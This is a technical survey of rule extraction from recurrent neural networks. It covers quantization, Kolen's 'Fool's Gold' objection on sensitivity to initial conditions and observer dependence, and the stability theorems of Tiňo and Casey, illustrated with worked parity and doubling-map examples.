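# Criticisms of rule extraction from recurrent neural networks and the problem of state stability

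## Recurrent networks, finite automata and how an automaton is extracted

Rule extraction from a recurrent neural network (RNN) means deriving a small symbolic model from a trained network. The model is usually a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a fixed table of moves between them. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1990s. An RNN reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps its memory in a vector of real numbers, the hidden state, which is hard to interpret directly. An automaton with four states is easier to read because it fits in a small diagram. The field's oldest dispute is whether the extracted automaton's states correspond to anything in the network.

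Some people extract an automaton to explain the network. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2005) describes the aim as a model that mimics the network well enough while being more transparent. Others want the automaton for verification. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of credit scoring and medical diagnosis, where a model may need validation before it is used. Still others want a model that takes less computation to run. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract automata that also write output, for tasks such as inflecting words. These automata suit mobile keyboards and embedded systems, and writing one by hand can take an expert about forty hours.

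An automaton that replaces the network to save computation needs accuracy, meaning that it gives the answers the target language requires. One used to explain or verify the network needs fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answers as the network, even when they are wrong.

### The network

Write h(t) for the hidden state after t symbols and x(t) for the t-th symbol. The network applies the same function at every step:

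h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

Training sets the parameters of f, which then stay fixed. The network's only record of earlier symbols is h(t−1), so two strings that lead to exactly the same vector are interchangeable from that point on. The arguments about stability mostly concern the harder case, in which two strings lead to nearly the same vector.

Designers usually encode a symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that symbol's place. In a first-order network, each hidden unit i adds up weighted hidden values and weighted inputs:

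h_i(t) = σ( Σ_j W_ij h_j(t−1) + Σ_k V_ik x_k(t) )

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the state of a network with N hidden units is a point inside an N-dimensional cube. The input symbol shifts the sum passed to the sigmoid, but the matrix W that multiplies the previous state is the same for every symbol.

A second-order network multiplies hidden values and inputs together before weighting them:

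h_i(t) = σ( Σ_j Σ_k W_ijk h_j(t−1) x_k(t) )

Only one x_k equals 1, so the sum over k selects a single matrix to apply to the memory, one for symbol a and another for symbol b. *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth) describes this as two ordinary networks that share their hidden units, with the input switching between them. An automaton's table has the same form, because a state and a symbol together determine the next state. *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues) argues that this makes such tables very easy to learn.

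In preliminary runs, Giles and colleagues extracted the same automata from first-order networks, although training took longer and succeeded less often. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that were trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000. Some later designs, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), add a separate memory cell, and h(t) must include that cell for the update rule above to hold.

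In most of this literature, the network is trained to accept or reject whole strings. Training reduces the squared error ½(target − answer)², where the answer is the final value of one unit and the target is 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. Training does not specify any states, so if the trained network has them, they formed because they helped it classify strings correctly.

### The automaton

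A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts: a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA begins in the start state, reads a string one symbol at a time, following the transition for each symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

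Two states are equivalent if every possible future input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Although there are infinitely many such sequences, a simple algorithm can determine which states of a DFA are equivalent. It starts with the accepting states in one group and the rejecting states in another. Whenever two states in a group move to different groups on the same symbol, it separates them, and it repeats this until no group splits. States that are still together are equivalent, and merging each group into one state, which is called minimization, yields the smallest DFA for the language.

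The standard test set is a collection of seven small languages over 0 and 1 that Tomita proposed in 1982. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, counted how many of the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less belong to each:

| Tomita grammar | Strings in the language | Members up to length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 11 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 6 |
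| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 652 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 1,103 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 683 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 683 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of these runs possibly empty | 561 |

The automata are small. Wang and colleagues give five states for number 3, four for number 4 and five for number 7. Some of the languages are still harder to learn than others. Changing any one symbol of a string in number 5 takes it out of the language, so no local pattern is enough to tell whether a string belongs. In one series of runs by Wang and colleagues, networks reached perfect test accuracy after about 40 passes through the data on numbers 3 and 4, and after about 800 on number 5.

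The same number does not always refer to the same language in different papers, so comparing them requires some care. For number 3, Wang and colleagues require only that the run of 0s directly after an odd run of 1s have even length. Their version includes 100110, which the wording in the table excludes. For number 5, Zeng and colleagues use a narrower language built from the pairs 01 and 10, which excludes 0000.

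### From hidden states to an automaton

The classical procedure comes from *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992). The analyst runs the trained network on many strings and records the hidden state after every symbol. The analyst then divides the space of hidden states into finitely many regions, a step called quantization. Each region becomes a state of the automaton, the region containing h(0) becomes the start state, and the network's outputs determine which states are accepting. For each region and symbol, the analyst records which region the network moves to, and finally merges equivalent states.

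The original quantization method uses a grid that divides the range of every hidden unit into q equal parts. With q = 2, for example, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the label 100. N units give q^N regions, so ten units at q = 3 give 59,049, although a network normally visits only a small fraction of them. The search begins at the starting vector, tries each symbol, and adds a new state whenever the network enters a region it has not visited before.

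Clustering instead groups the recorded vectors by how close together they are. The most common method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues got more reliable results with a large k, for example 20, on machines that had at most seven states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) also sets k to 20 and reports that the results are not particularly sensitive to this choice. A larger k than necessary does little harm, because the extra clusters become redundant states that minimization removes. Too small a k is a more serious problem because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it can force two different states into one cluster, which then seems to have transitions to two different states on the same symbol.

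Such conflicts are common, and there are several ways to handle them. Zeng and colleagues avoided them by setting the network to the exact centre of a cluster, applying a symbol, and taking the centre nearest to the result as the next state. The more common remedy, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), is to keep the most frequent transition and drop the rest. Both methods produce a deterministic automaton regardless of how the network behaves. The discarded transitions could have been outliers or a sign that the region did not correspond to a single state.

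Other researchers redraw the regions when they find a conflict. Watrous and Kuhn moved or removed their dividing lines when one state led to two others on the same symbol, split any state that received contradictory verdicts, and started again. They acknowledged that if no division succeeds, the network may have no finite-state interpretation. Ginn and colleagues split a conflicted cluster by training a small classifier to tell its members apart, though they too drop conflicting transitions that occur rarely.

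Giles and colleagues tested the grid fairly strictly, using a random ten-state grammar that a program generated and they did not look at. They trained second-order networks with six and ten hidden units on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, then extracted automata at several values of q. They got the same ten-state machine from a ten-unit network at q = 2 and from a six-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4. The other settings gave machines that were all different and mostly very large. The researchers guessed that the small recurring machine was the right one, and it was. The networks still misclassified a few strings, usually under 1% of the 65,535 they were tested on, whereas the automaton classifies strings of any length correctly. The automaton is therefore excellent in accuracy but slightly lacking in fidelity, because it disagrees with the network on those strings.

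### Parity, worked through

The smallest DFA for the language of strings over a and b with an even number of a's has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", which is also the accepting state. Reading an a switches the state, and reading a b leaves it unchanged.

A network with a single hidden unit can do the same if the symbol selects the weights, with a constant added to each sum. The numbers here are invented:

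on a: h(t) = σ(3 − 6h(t−1))

on b: h(t) = σ(6h(t−1) − 3)

Let h(0) be 0.60, and let the network accept when the final value is above 0.5. Two short runs give these hidden values:

| Input | Start | After 1 symbol | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaaa | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| baba | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

The values are all either at least 0.60 or at most 0.35, so a grid with q = 2, which cuts at 0.5, separates the two groups. Every a in the table moves the network across the cut, and every b leaves it on the same side. The upper region is accepting and contains the starting value, so the extracted automaton is the parity automaton, with no states left to merge.

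With q = 4, the cuts fall at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The region from 0.5 to 0.75 now holds 0.60, 0.65 and 0.71. On an a, the first two go to 0.35 and 0.29, in the region just below 0.5, while the third goes to 0.23, in the lowest region. This is a conflict of the kind described above, and a majority vote settles it two to one. A few more strings fill in the missing transitions and give a four-state machine. Minimization puts the two upper regions in one group and the two lower regions in another. An a always leads to the other group and a b always leads to the same one, so neither group splits and the result is again the two-state machine. The conflict did not affect the result because both competing destinations were "odd".

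### The assumption behind the procedure

Extraction works if, for any two hidden states in the same region and any string of further symbols, the network produces the same outputs from both. This is state equivalence applied to points in a continuous space.

The assumption can be proved for the parity network. From any starting value, a b keeps the network on the same side of 0.5 and an a moves it to the other side. For a network with many units, trained on examples, the analyst usually has only the sampled strings as evidence. Giles and colleagues stated the assumption as a hypothesis that during training the network begins to divide its space into fairly well-separated regions, each representing a state of some DFA. Later papers call this the clustering hypothesis.

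The procedure groups points that are close together, but nearby points can lead to different behavior on later input. Minimization does compare later behavior, but only as recorded in the table that quantization produced. It can therefore merge states that the grid split unnecessarily, as it did for parity at q = 4, but it cannot separate states that the grid wrongly combined. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen used this gap between closeness and later behavior to argue that the extracted machine may be an illusion. Other researchers avoid relying on regions as far as possible, and instead query the network and check the automaton against its answers.

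### Three uses of the word "stability"

Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because authors use "stable" for different properties. *State stability* means that the hidden states representing one automaton state keep behaving as that state, however long the input and despite small disturbances. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) studies this property in networks that acquire their clusters through training with noise in the recurrent units. *Accuracy on long strings* measures only whether the network's answers are correct. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, connect the two by attributing poor performance on long strings to unstable internal states. *Extraction consistency* is a property of the analysis and describes how little the extracted automaton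 varies between training runs and settings. When Wang and colleagues write that rules "can be stably extracted", they mean that they keep extracting the correct DFA as they vary the network's size, its training time, its starting vector and the number of clusters.

Halving the parity network's weights leaves the extracted automaton correct but makes the network's states vulnerable to small disturbances. An a now gives σ(1.5 − 3h) and a b gives σ(3h − 1.5). Each step shrinks the state's distance from 0.5 by about a quarter, and after twenty symbols the "even" and "odd" values lie less than a thousandth apart. In exact arithmetic the network still answers correctly at every length, and a cut at 0.5 always returns the parity automaton. But a disturbance of 0.001 can turn "even" into "odd". With the original weights, the two groups settle near 0.93 and 0.07, and a disturbance of 0.05 shrinks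 to less than half its size at the next step.

Trained networks show a similar split. One of Watrous and Kuhn's networks, with three state units, learned Tomita grammar 1 and classified every string up to length 15 correctly. When it was given a string of a hundred 1s, which it should have accepted, its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol and its output fell to near zero. Watrous and Kuhn nevertheless extracted a correct automaton from it.

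## The objection that the extracted automaton is an illusion

John Kolen, then at Ohio State University, presented *Fool's Gold* at the NIPS conference in 1993, only a few years after researchers began extracting automata from recurrent networks. He argued that some of the results were illusions. In his view, small differences between hidden states can grow until an extracted state no longer behaves as a single state. He added that an analyst can extract a different kind of machine from the same system by measuring it differently.

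### Small differences that grow

Kolen's starting point is that any extraction method should respect state equivalence, as minimization does. Quantization goes by closeness instead.

Closeness is a reasonable guide in a feed-forward network because the input passes only once through a few layers. If each layer can at most double the gap between two points, three layers can stretch it at most eightfold, so points that start very close together stay fairly close. A recurrent network applies its function again at every symbol, so after fifty symbols the same doubling could multiply a gap by 2^50, or about a million billion. Kolen argues in topological terms that clustering works on feed-forward networks because each layer preserves neighbourhoods, but that it may fail on the repeated transformations of a recurrent network.

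The gap cannot grow forever, because the hidden state is bounded. But a system can repeatedly stretch small gaps and fold the result back into the same space. The exponential growth of small differences between nearby starting points is called sensitivity to initial conditions. It occurs within an attractor, the set of states the system settles into, and is one of the three conditions that mathematicians have used to define chaos.

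If a network behaves this way, every region, however small, contains points that eventually end up in different regions after the same symbols. The extracted table then has two possible next states for the same state and symbol, so the machine looks nondeterministic although the network is deterministic.

A finer grid only postpones the split. If gaps double at each step, halving the width of every region delays the split by one step. With ten hidden units, going from q = 3 to q = 6 achieves that one-step delay but raises the number of possible regions from 59,049 to about 60 million.

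### An example with a doubling map

One of Kolen's illustrations is a system whose state is a single number x between 0 and 1. At each step the system doubles x and drops the whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). An observer sees only the letter A, B or C, depending on whether x is in the lowest, middle or top third of the range.

Take two starting values, 0.2 and 0.2001. The doubling can be followed by hand:

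| Step | From 0.2 | Letter | From 0.2001 | Letter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | A | 0.2001 | A | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.4 | B | 0.4002 | B | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.8 | C | 0.8004 | C | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.6 | B | 0.6008 | B | 0.0008 |
| 8 | 0.2 | A | 0.2256 | A | 0.0256 |
| 9 | 0.4 | B | 0.4512 | B | 0.0512 |
| 10 | 0.8 | C | 0.9024 | C | 0.1024 |
| 11 | 0.6 | B | 0.8048 | C | 0.2048 |
| 12 | 0.2 | A | 0.6096 | B | 0.4096 |

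The letters first differ at step 11. Starting the second value much closer, at 0.200000001, delays the first difference only to step 27.

Suppose an analyst treats the three thirds, A, B and C, as states. Values in the lower half of A stay in A, and values in the upper half go to B. B splits evenly between C and A, and C splits evenly between B and C. Keeping only the most frequent transition from each state would not help, because in an evenly spread sample both transitions are equally frequent.

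An analyst who had only the run from 0.2 would extract a deterministic machine with four states that cycles through A, B, C, B. In that run, A and C always lead to B. The only conflict is in B, where 0.4 leads to C and 0.6 leads to A, and splitting B at 0.5 removes it. The machine is always correct for 0.2 but fails for 0.2001 from step 11 on. The values from 0.2001 do eventually repeat, but the smallest deterministic machine that produces their letters exactly has 504 states. For an irrational starting value, the letters never settle into a cycle, so no finite deterministic machine produces them.

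Kolen warns that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many. The analyst sees conflicting transitions in both. Kolen allows that mathematical analysis can sometimes distinguish them.

### Kolen's three-unit network

The doubling map is not a neural network, so Kolen also built a recurrent network with the same property. It has three state units and receives no input symbols. Each step multiplies the state by a weight matrix and applies tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. The output is A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise.

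Kolen started 1,000 copies of the network from points inside a ball of radius 0.01 and followed the cloud:

| Iteration | The 1,000 points | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a ball of radius 0.01 | A |
| 1 | in another corner of the space, stretched along one dimension | B |
| 7 | on both sides of the output boundary for the first time | A and B |
| 10 | no longer recognisable as a ball | A |
| 17 | beginning to spread along a two-dimensional sheet | A and B |
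| 50 | spread over the whole attractor | A and B |

The largest distance between any two points grew exponentially, then levelled off once the points covered the attractor. At iteration 10 all the points were back on one side of the boundary, so an analyst who checked the outputs only then would have seen no sign of a problem.

The ball is small by the standards of extraction. A grid with cells about as wide as the ball would need 100 divisions per unit, or a million cells for three units. Even at that resolution, points in the same cell could give different outputs within seven steps.

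### What the network example leaves open

Kolen constructed this network by hand rather than training it. It proves that quantization can fail at every resolution for a small network of the usual kind. Such networks can also have steady, periodic or quasi-periodic orbits instead of chaotic ones (Tiňo, Horne and Giles, 2001). How often training leads to chaos has to be measured, and later researchers have looked for failures of this kind in trained networks.

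The missing input also matters. A classifier starts every string from the same vector h(0), so there is no ball of starting points. But the many strings that should lead to the same automaton state usually produce slightly different vectors, and these vectors correspond to Kolen's 1,000 points.

Kolen's network has no correct outputs to match, so its outputs can diverge without error. When a network is trained to match a target automaton, two strings that lead to the same state of that automaton must both be accepted or both be rejected after any shared continuation. If their vectors drift to opposite sides of the output boundary as the network reads the same further symbols, it misclassifies at least one of the extended strings.

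A network can stretch some gaps between states without being sensitive to initial conditions. The one-unit parity network with weights of 6 stretches gaps near 0.5, where its slope is 1.5. When the network reads b's, the values 0.51 and 0.52 move apart at first. Both then approach 0.93, where the slope is about 0.4, and the gap closes again. Only points on opposite sides of 0.5 stay apart, and 0.5 is where the analyst divides the states. Kolen's argument applies only if the network keeps stretching gaps on average as it reads more input.

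### Clusters in networks that have learned nothing

*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) also challenges the use of clusters as evidence that networks learn states. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had trained a network to predict the next symbol in strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton used in psychology experiments on implicit learning. They found that the network's hidden states clustered by recent symbols and attributed this to training, but their own diagrams showed clusters before training.

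Kolen tested an untrained network with two state units and five input symbols. He drew its parameters at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ran every Reber string of up to eight symbols through it, and recorded the hidden state after each one. The hidden states clustered according to the last two symbols read. In the Reber grammar, those two symbols determine the automaton's state, so the clusters matched the states of an automaton that the network had never learned. A second-order network with random parameters gave similar results.

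The explanation is that these random networks shrink distances. Kolen illustrates it with three maps on a square, each of which halves both coordinates and then places the result in a different quarter:

map 1: (x, y) → (x/2, y/2 + 1/2)

map 2: (x, y) → (x/2, y/2)

map 3: (x, y) → (x/2 + 1/2, y/2)

If each map stands for an input symbol, the last symbol determines which quarter of the square the point is in. The symbol before it determines which quarter of that quarter, and so on back through the string. Two strings that end in the same ten symbols lead to points at most 1/1,024 apart in each coordinate, whatever their starting points, so the maps alone are enough to cluster points by recent history.

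Kolen concludes that the most cited discovery credited to training recurrent networks does not depend on training. He thinks training mostly adjusts how the network reads its outputs from clusters that already existed. One could always construct an output function that attaches the correct state labels to a random network's clusters. A reader of the resulting diagram might then credit the network with knowledge that came from the labels.

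This weakens the case for treating clusters as proof of learning, but it is in tension with the argument in *Fool's Gold*. That argument relies on sensitivity to initial conditions, which requires small differences between hidden states to grow. In the random networks these differences shrink, so two nearby states stay close on any shared future input, and a sufficiently fine partition will not split in the way Kolen described. Clusters found in such a network are therefore stable, although they may only record the last few symbols.

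The Reber grammar is also a favourable case for the objection, since the last two symbols are enough to determine its state. For parity, however, the strings abbb…b and bbbb…b differ however many b's follow, so the network must retain information about the first symbol indefinitely. A network that brings all hidden states closer together on every symbol eventually makes these two indistinguishable in practice. To keep them apart, it must increase the distance between states somewhere, as the one-unit parity network does around 0.5. Clusters that separate the parities over long strings are therefore harder to explain without training than clusters that reflect the last two symbols. Even on the Reber grammar, the random network had not learned the task. Kolen noted that valid and arbitrary strings led to similar states, so an output unit with a straight boundary would have trouble separating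 them.

### The observers' paradox

Kolen's other argument in *Fool's Gold*, which does not depend on growing gaps, came out of joint work with Jordan Pollack. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (Kolen and Pollack, 1993) gives the longer version. Kolen and Pollack had hoped to match the dynamics of recurrent networks to Noam Chomsky's hierarchy of formal languages. After many failed attempts, they began to doubt that a physical system has a place in the hierarchy at all.

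Chomsky's hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. A finite automaton is enough for a regular language. A context-free language may also need a stack, a memory of unlimited depth in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. The language rⁿlⁿ, in which some number of r's precedes the same number of l's, is context-free but not regular, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count arbitrarily high. A single stack is not enough for rⁿcⁿlⁿ, which is context-sensitive.

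Kolen and Pollack distinguish a system's place in Chomsky's hierarchy from its complexion, the number of states it seems to have. Complexion fairly obviously depends on the observer. A rock never changes state at an everyday level of description, but it passes through a vast number of states at the level of atoms. Kolen and Pollack's example is meant to show that a system's place in the hierarchy also depends on the observer, even though it looks more like a property of the system itself.

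Picture a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is to the right of a dividing line through the centre and l if it is to the left. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between observations, each half of the orbit takes three or four observations. Another observer of the same wheel divides the orbit into three equal parts and writes r, c or l. Starting 5 degrees past the first boundary, they get these records:

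| Rotation | Two regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rrrrllll | rrrcclll |
| 2 | rrrllll | rrcclll |
| 3 | rrrllll | rrcccll |
| 4 | rrrrlll | rrcccll |
| 5 | rrrrlll | rrrccll |

After the fifth rotation the dot is back where it started and the records repeat. Kolen and Pollack call each line a sentence. With two regions, a wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, and the numbers of r's and l's in each differ by at most one. With three regions it produces at most seven, and the letter counts in each again differ by at most one.

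A finite automaton can describe a single wheel of this kind, because the wheel's set of sentences is finite and therefore a regular language. A machine with 36 states can reproduce either of the records above forever. To get a richer language, Kolen and Pollack collect sentences from wheels turning at many different speeds. Slower wheels have longer runs, so the collection contains sentences of every length. Kolen and Pollack compare this to inducing English from the language abilities of its individual speakers. When the observer divides the wheels into two regions, each sentence is a run of r's and a run of l's that differ in length by at most one, and the combined language is context-free. The same wheels produce a context-sensitive language if the observer uses three regions instead.

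The step from one wheel to a population is the weakest point of the example, and they also offer a version with a single system. A chaotic process slowly varies the speed of one rotating point, so over time it behaves like the whole population. They counted consecutive r's and l's, in runs that reached into the hundreds, and plotted one count against the other. The points fell along a diagonal, as they also did in a three-dimensional plot for three regions.

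They use the pumping lemma to argue that the diagonal rules out a regular language. A finite automaton that reads a string with more symbols than it has states must enter some state twice. The piece of the string between the two visits can then be repeated any number of times without affecting whether the automaton accepts. Repeating a piece made only of r's adds r's without adding l's, which would give a straight line along one axis of the plot, and a piece made only of l's would give a line along the other. Repeating a piece that contains both letters would break the pattern of one run followed by another, so none of these gives a diagonal. The argument requires the diagonal to continue without limit, since a large enough automaton can recognize any finite set of sentences.

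Kolen and Pollack anticipate the reply that the wheel's speed and angle together act as a stack. They answer that a real stack can store and remove arbitrary symbols, which the wheel cannot do. The counts balance only because the dot covers equal angles in equal times and the observer has cut its orbit into equal parts. The language's complexity also depends on where the observer chooses to end a sentence. If a sentence runs from one group of r's through the l's to the end of the next group of r's, the language is context-sensitive even with only two regions. Kolen and Pollack conclude that the computational complexity of a physical system cannot be an objective property of the system alone.

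This conclusion touches on a philosophical dispute about when a physical system implements a computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any open physical system can be interpreted after the fact as any finite automaton. John Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him must be running the WordStar word processor, if someone could pick out the right bits. Kolen and Pollack say that neither considered how the observer affects the system's place in Chomsky's hierarchy. Leupold goes further, using a formal model called Computing by Observing to describe one process that different observers can interpret as computing any function a program could compute. His observers have to do a little computing themselves, however, so one could argue that part of the computation is in the observer. This is also a natural worry about extraction methods with many adjustable settings.

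### What a classifier's task fixes in advance

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen applies the paradox directly to extraction and says that it is the researcher's bias that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton. But an observer has much less freedom with a trained classifier than with the wheel. The observer of the wheel chooses the letters, the boundaries and where each sentence ends. For a network trained to accept or reject strings, the task supplies the strings, their symbols and the correct verdicts. Once the threshold between accepting and rejecting is fixed, the set of strings the network accepts does not depend on how anyone later divides up the hidden states.

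If that set is a regular language, it has exactly one smallest DFA. The analyst's partition may fail to reveal that DFA, but it doesn't change which one is correct. This is why the parity network gave the same two-state machine at q = 2 and q = 4. A partition that groups inequivalent states together can still yield a wrong machine, and an analyst who sees only the machine may not notice. The paradox therefore remains a criticism of how analysts choose their regions. Wang and colleagues later responded with experiments on extraction consistency.

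The output threshold could be another way for the observer to influence the language, since somebody has to decide that 0.5 separates acceptance from rejection. In the parity network with its original weights and a starting value of 0.60, every "even" value is at least 0.60 and every "odd" value is below 0.36, so any threshold from 0.36 to 0.59 gives the same language. With the weights halved, both groups drift towards 0.5, and moving the threshold to 0.51 makes the network reject every string of eight or more symbols. This seemingly trivial change turns an infinite language into a small finite one. In these networks, the observer's influence over the language depends on how well the hidden states stay apart, which is also what matters in the sensitivity argument.

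### When the network is thrown away

Kolen ends *Fool's Gold* by saying that the force of the objection depends on what the automaton is for. If a researcher uses the network only to design a finite automaton and then discards the network, he says, its actual dynamics may not matter.

He compares this use with methods for linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. The possible solutions form a solid shape with flat sides. Some algorithms move along its edges from corner to corner, while interior methods go through the middle and still reach an optimal solution. Traditional algorithms for learning automata resemble the edge-following methods, since every candidate they consider is an automaton. Training a recurrent network is more like an interior method because it moves through a continuous range of systems, each with several possible finite-state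 interpretations. Extraction then picks out an automaton at the end.

The random ten-state grammar that Giles and colleagues used illustrates what this concession allows. Anyone who wanted the grammar could use the extracted automaton and ignore the networks, which still made a few mistakes. Tiňo describes extracting finite-state representations as a widely used way to stabilize performance in grammar learning, where long sequences cause problems for the networks.

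A researcher who wants only the automaton can test it on labelled strings without knowing anything about hidden states. But a bank that extracts an automaton to check a credit-scoring network, and then keeps using the network, needs the automaton to match the network on inputs that may be longer than any it has tested. Kolen's concession does not cover that case.

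## The defence that reliable recognition requires stable states

Kolen's three-unit network had no task, so it could not make errors. A network that must classify every string correctly is much more constrained. In the second half of the 1990s, several researchers proved how strong these constraints are, and their theorems are the main theoretical defence of extraction. Lee Giles, one of the inventors of the grid method, co-wrote two of the papers.

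### Equivalence classes of hidden states

Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the trained network as a state machine in which every point of the hidden space is a state. They assume that the network exactly mimics some finite machine, giving the same output after every symbol of every possible string. They also assume that the finite machine is reduced, meaning that no two of its states are equivalent.

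If two strings, u and v, lead the machine to the same state, any string w that follows produces the same outputs in both cases. The network matches those outputs, so the hidden states it reaches after u and v are equivalent, even if they lie far apart. If u and v lead the machine to different states, the outputs differ for some w. The network matches that difference too, so its two hidden states are not equivalent.

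The hidden states that the network can reach therefore fall into exactly as many equivalence classes as the machine has states. Treating each class as a single state gives a finite machine that is isomorphic to the target, so the two differ only in the names of their states. The network's outputs alone determine the classes, so this requires no grid or clustering. Kolen's doubling map does not meet the assumption, because any two different values of x eventually produce different letters. Each class is therefore a single point, and there are infinitely many classes.

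Growing gaps between hidden states are harmless as long as both states stay in the same class. Suppose the one-unit parity network had a second number in its hidden state, which followed the doubling map and had no effect on the output. Two hidden states that differed by 0.0001 in that number would differ by about 0.4 twelve symbols later, but the network would still give the same outputs from both, whatever input followed. A grid would produce many conflicting transitions along the second number. If it cut the first number at 0.5, the conflicting destinations would all have the same parity, and minimization would merge the grid's cells into two states. Kolen's sensitivity to initial conditions is a problem only when it moves two equivalent hidden states into different classes, which never happens in a network that exactly mimics a finite machine.

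The theorem guarantees that the classes exist, but they could still have shapes that no practical grid can match. Any single test string divides the hidden space into open regions, meaning that each point's close neighbours give the same outputs as it does on that string. A class is the intersection of such regions over infinitely many strings, and an infinite intersection of open regions need not be open. Tiňo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a class that is not open contains a hidden state with inequivalent states arbitrarily close to it, where an arbitrarily small disturbance can make the network fail. The parity network has such a point at exactly 0.5. Both symbols leave the state unchanged there, so the network rejects every string from that point, but the slightest increase makes it behave as "even". The network never reaches that point from a starting value of 0.60.

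Tiňo and colleagues trained small networks with two or three state units to see what the classes look like in practice. They covered the hidden space of a two-unit network with a grid of several hundred points on each side, ran a set of short test strings from every point, and grouped the points that gave the same outputs. For a three-state machine they found three connected regions of simple shape. They took this as support for using grids and clustering on simple tasks, and said the question needed more study. The regions are approximations because the set of test strings was finite, and a result from a two-unit network is weak evidence about the shapes possible in a hundred dimensions.

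### Loops and cycles

A loop in an automaton is a transition from a state back to itself. In the parity automaton, the symbol b loops on both states. If a hidden state belongs to the class "even", the automaton stays in "even" after reading b, so the network's next hidden state must also belong to "even". The update for b therefore maps the class into itself, and no number of repeated b's can take the network out of it.

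Cycles work similarly. The symbol a switches the parity automaton between "even" and "odd", so two a's map each class into itself. More generally, if repeating a symbol cycles the automaton through m states, then m repetitions map each of the m classes into itself.

A region of this kind need not contain an attractor, such as a fixed point that draws in the states around it. A fixed point is a hidden state that a symbol leaves unchanged. Tiňo and colleagues note that an update that leaves every point where it is maps every region into itself but attracts nothing. The parity network with halved weights is a more instructive example. When it reads a b, every value above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so the "even" region maps into itself. But repeated b's move these values towards 0.5, which lies on the edge of the region and also attracts the "odd" values from the other side. In exact arithmetic this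 network recognises parity perfectly, although neither of its two states has its own attractor.

The networks that Tiňo and colleagues trained did have stable states. In the three-state machine, every loop corresponded to an attracting fixed point inside the right region, and a cycle between two states corresponded to an attracting orbit alternating between two points. A network with three state units learned another machine's five-state cycle as an attracting orbit of five points. They saw no other stable representation of a loop in their simulations. They also proved that if the hidden states of a class cluster around a corner of the cube, multiplying all the weights by a large enough factor produces an attracting fixed point near that corner.

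### Casey's theorem

The halved parity network differs from the original in its behaviour under noise. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) includes noise in its definition of recognition for a practical reason. Any network that runs on a digital computer makes rounding errors, and only solutions that survive them are of interest.

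In the set-up that Tiňo and colleagues summarise, the hidden state after each symbol may differ from its exact value by any amount smaller than some fixed ε. The designer marks out an accepting region and a rejecting region, both closed, meaning that each includes its boundary. The network recognises a language if, whatever the disturbances, every string in the language leads to the accepting region and every other string leads to the rejecting region. Casey proved that if such a network recognises a regular language, then for every loop in the language's smallest DFA, the update for the loop's symbol has an attractor in the hidden space. Casey also proved that grid extraction is consistent, meaning that finitely many grid cells are always enough to cover the classes without mixing them.

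Noise matters because a network that tolerates it must have an attractor for each loop in the automaton. For an automaton state q, let R(q) be the set of hidden states that the noisy network can reach on strings leading to q. If symbol x is a loop on q, then reading x from any point in R(q) and adding any disturbance smaller than ε gives another point in R(q). The update for x therefore maps R(q) into itself with a margin of ε on every side. A region that a continuous map sends strictly inside itself must contain an attractor, which is the set that remains after applying the map repeatedly. The halved parity network has no such margin, because its "even" values come arbitrarily close to 0.5.

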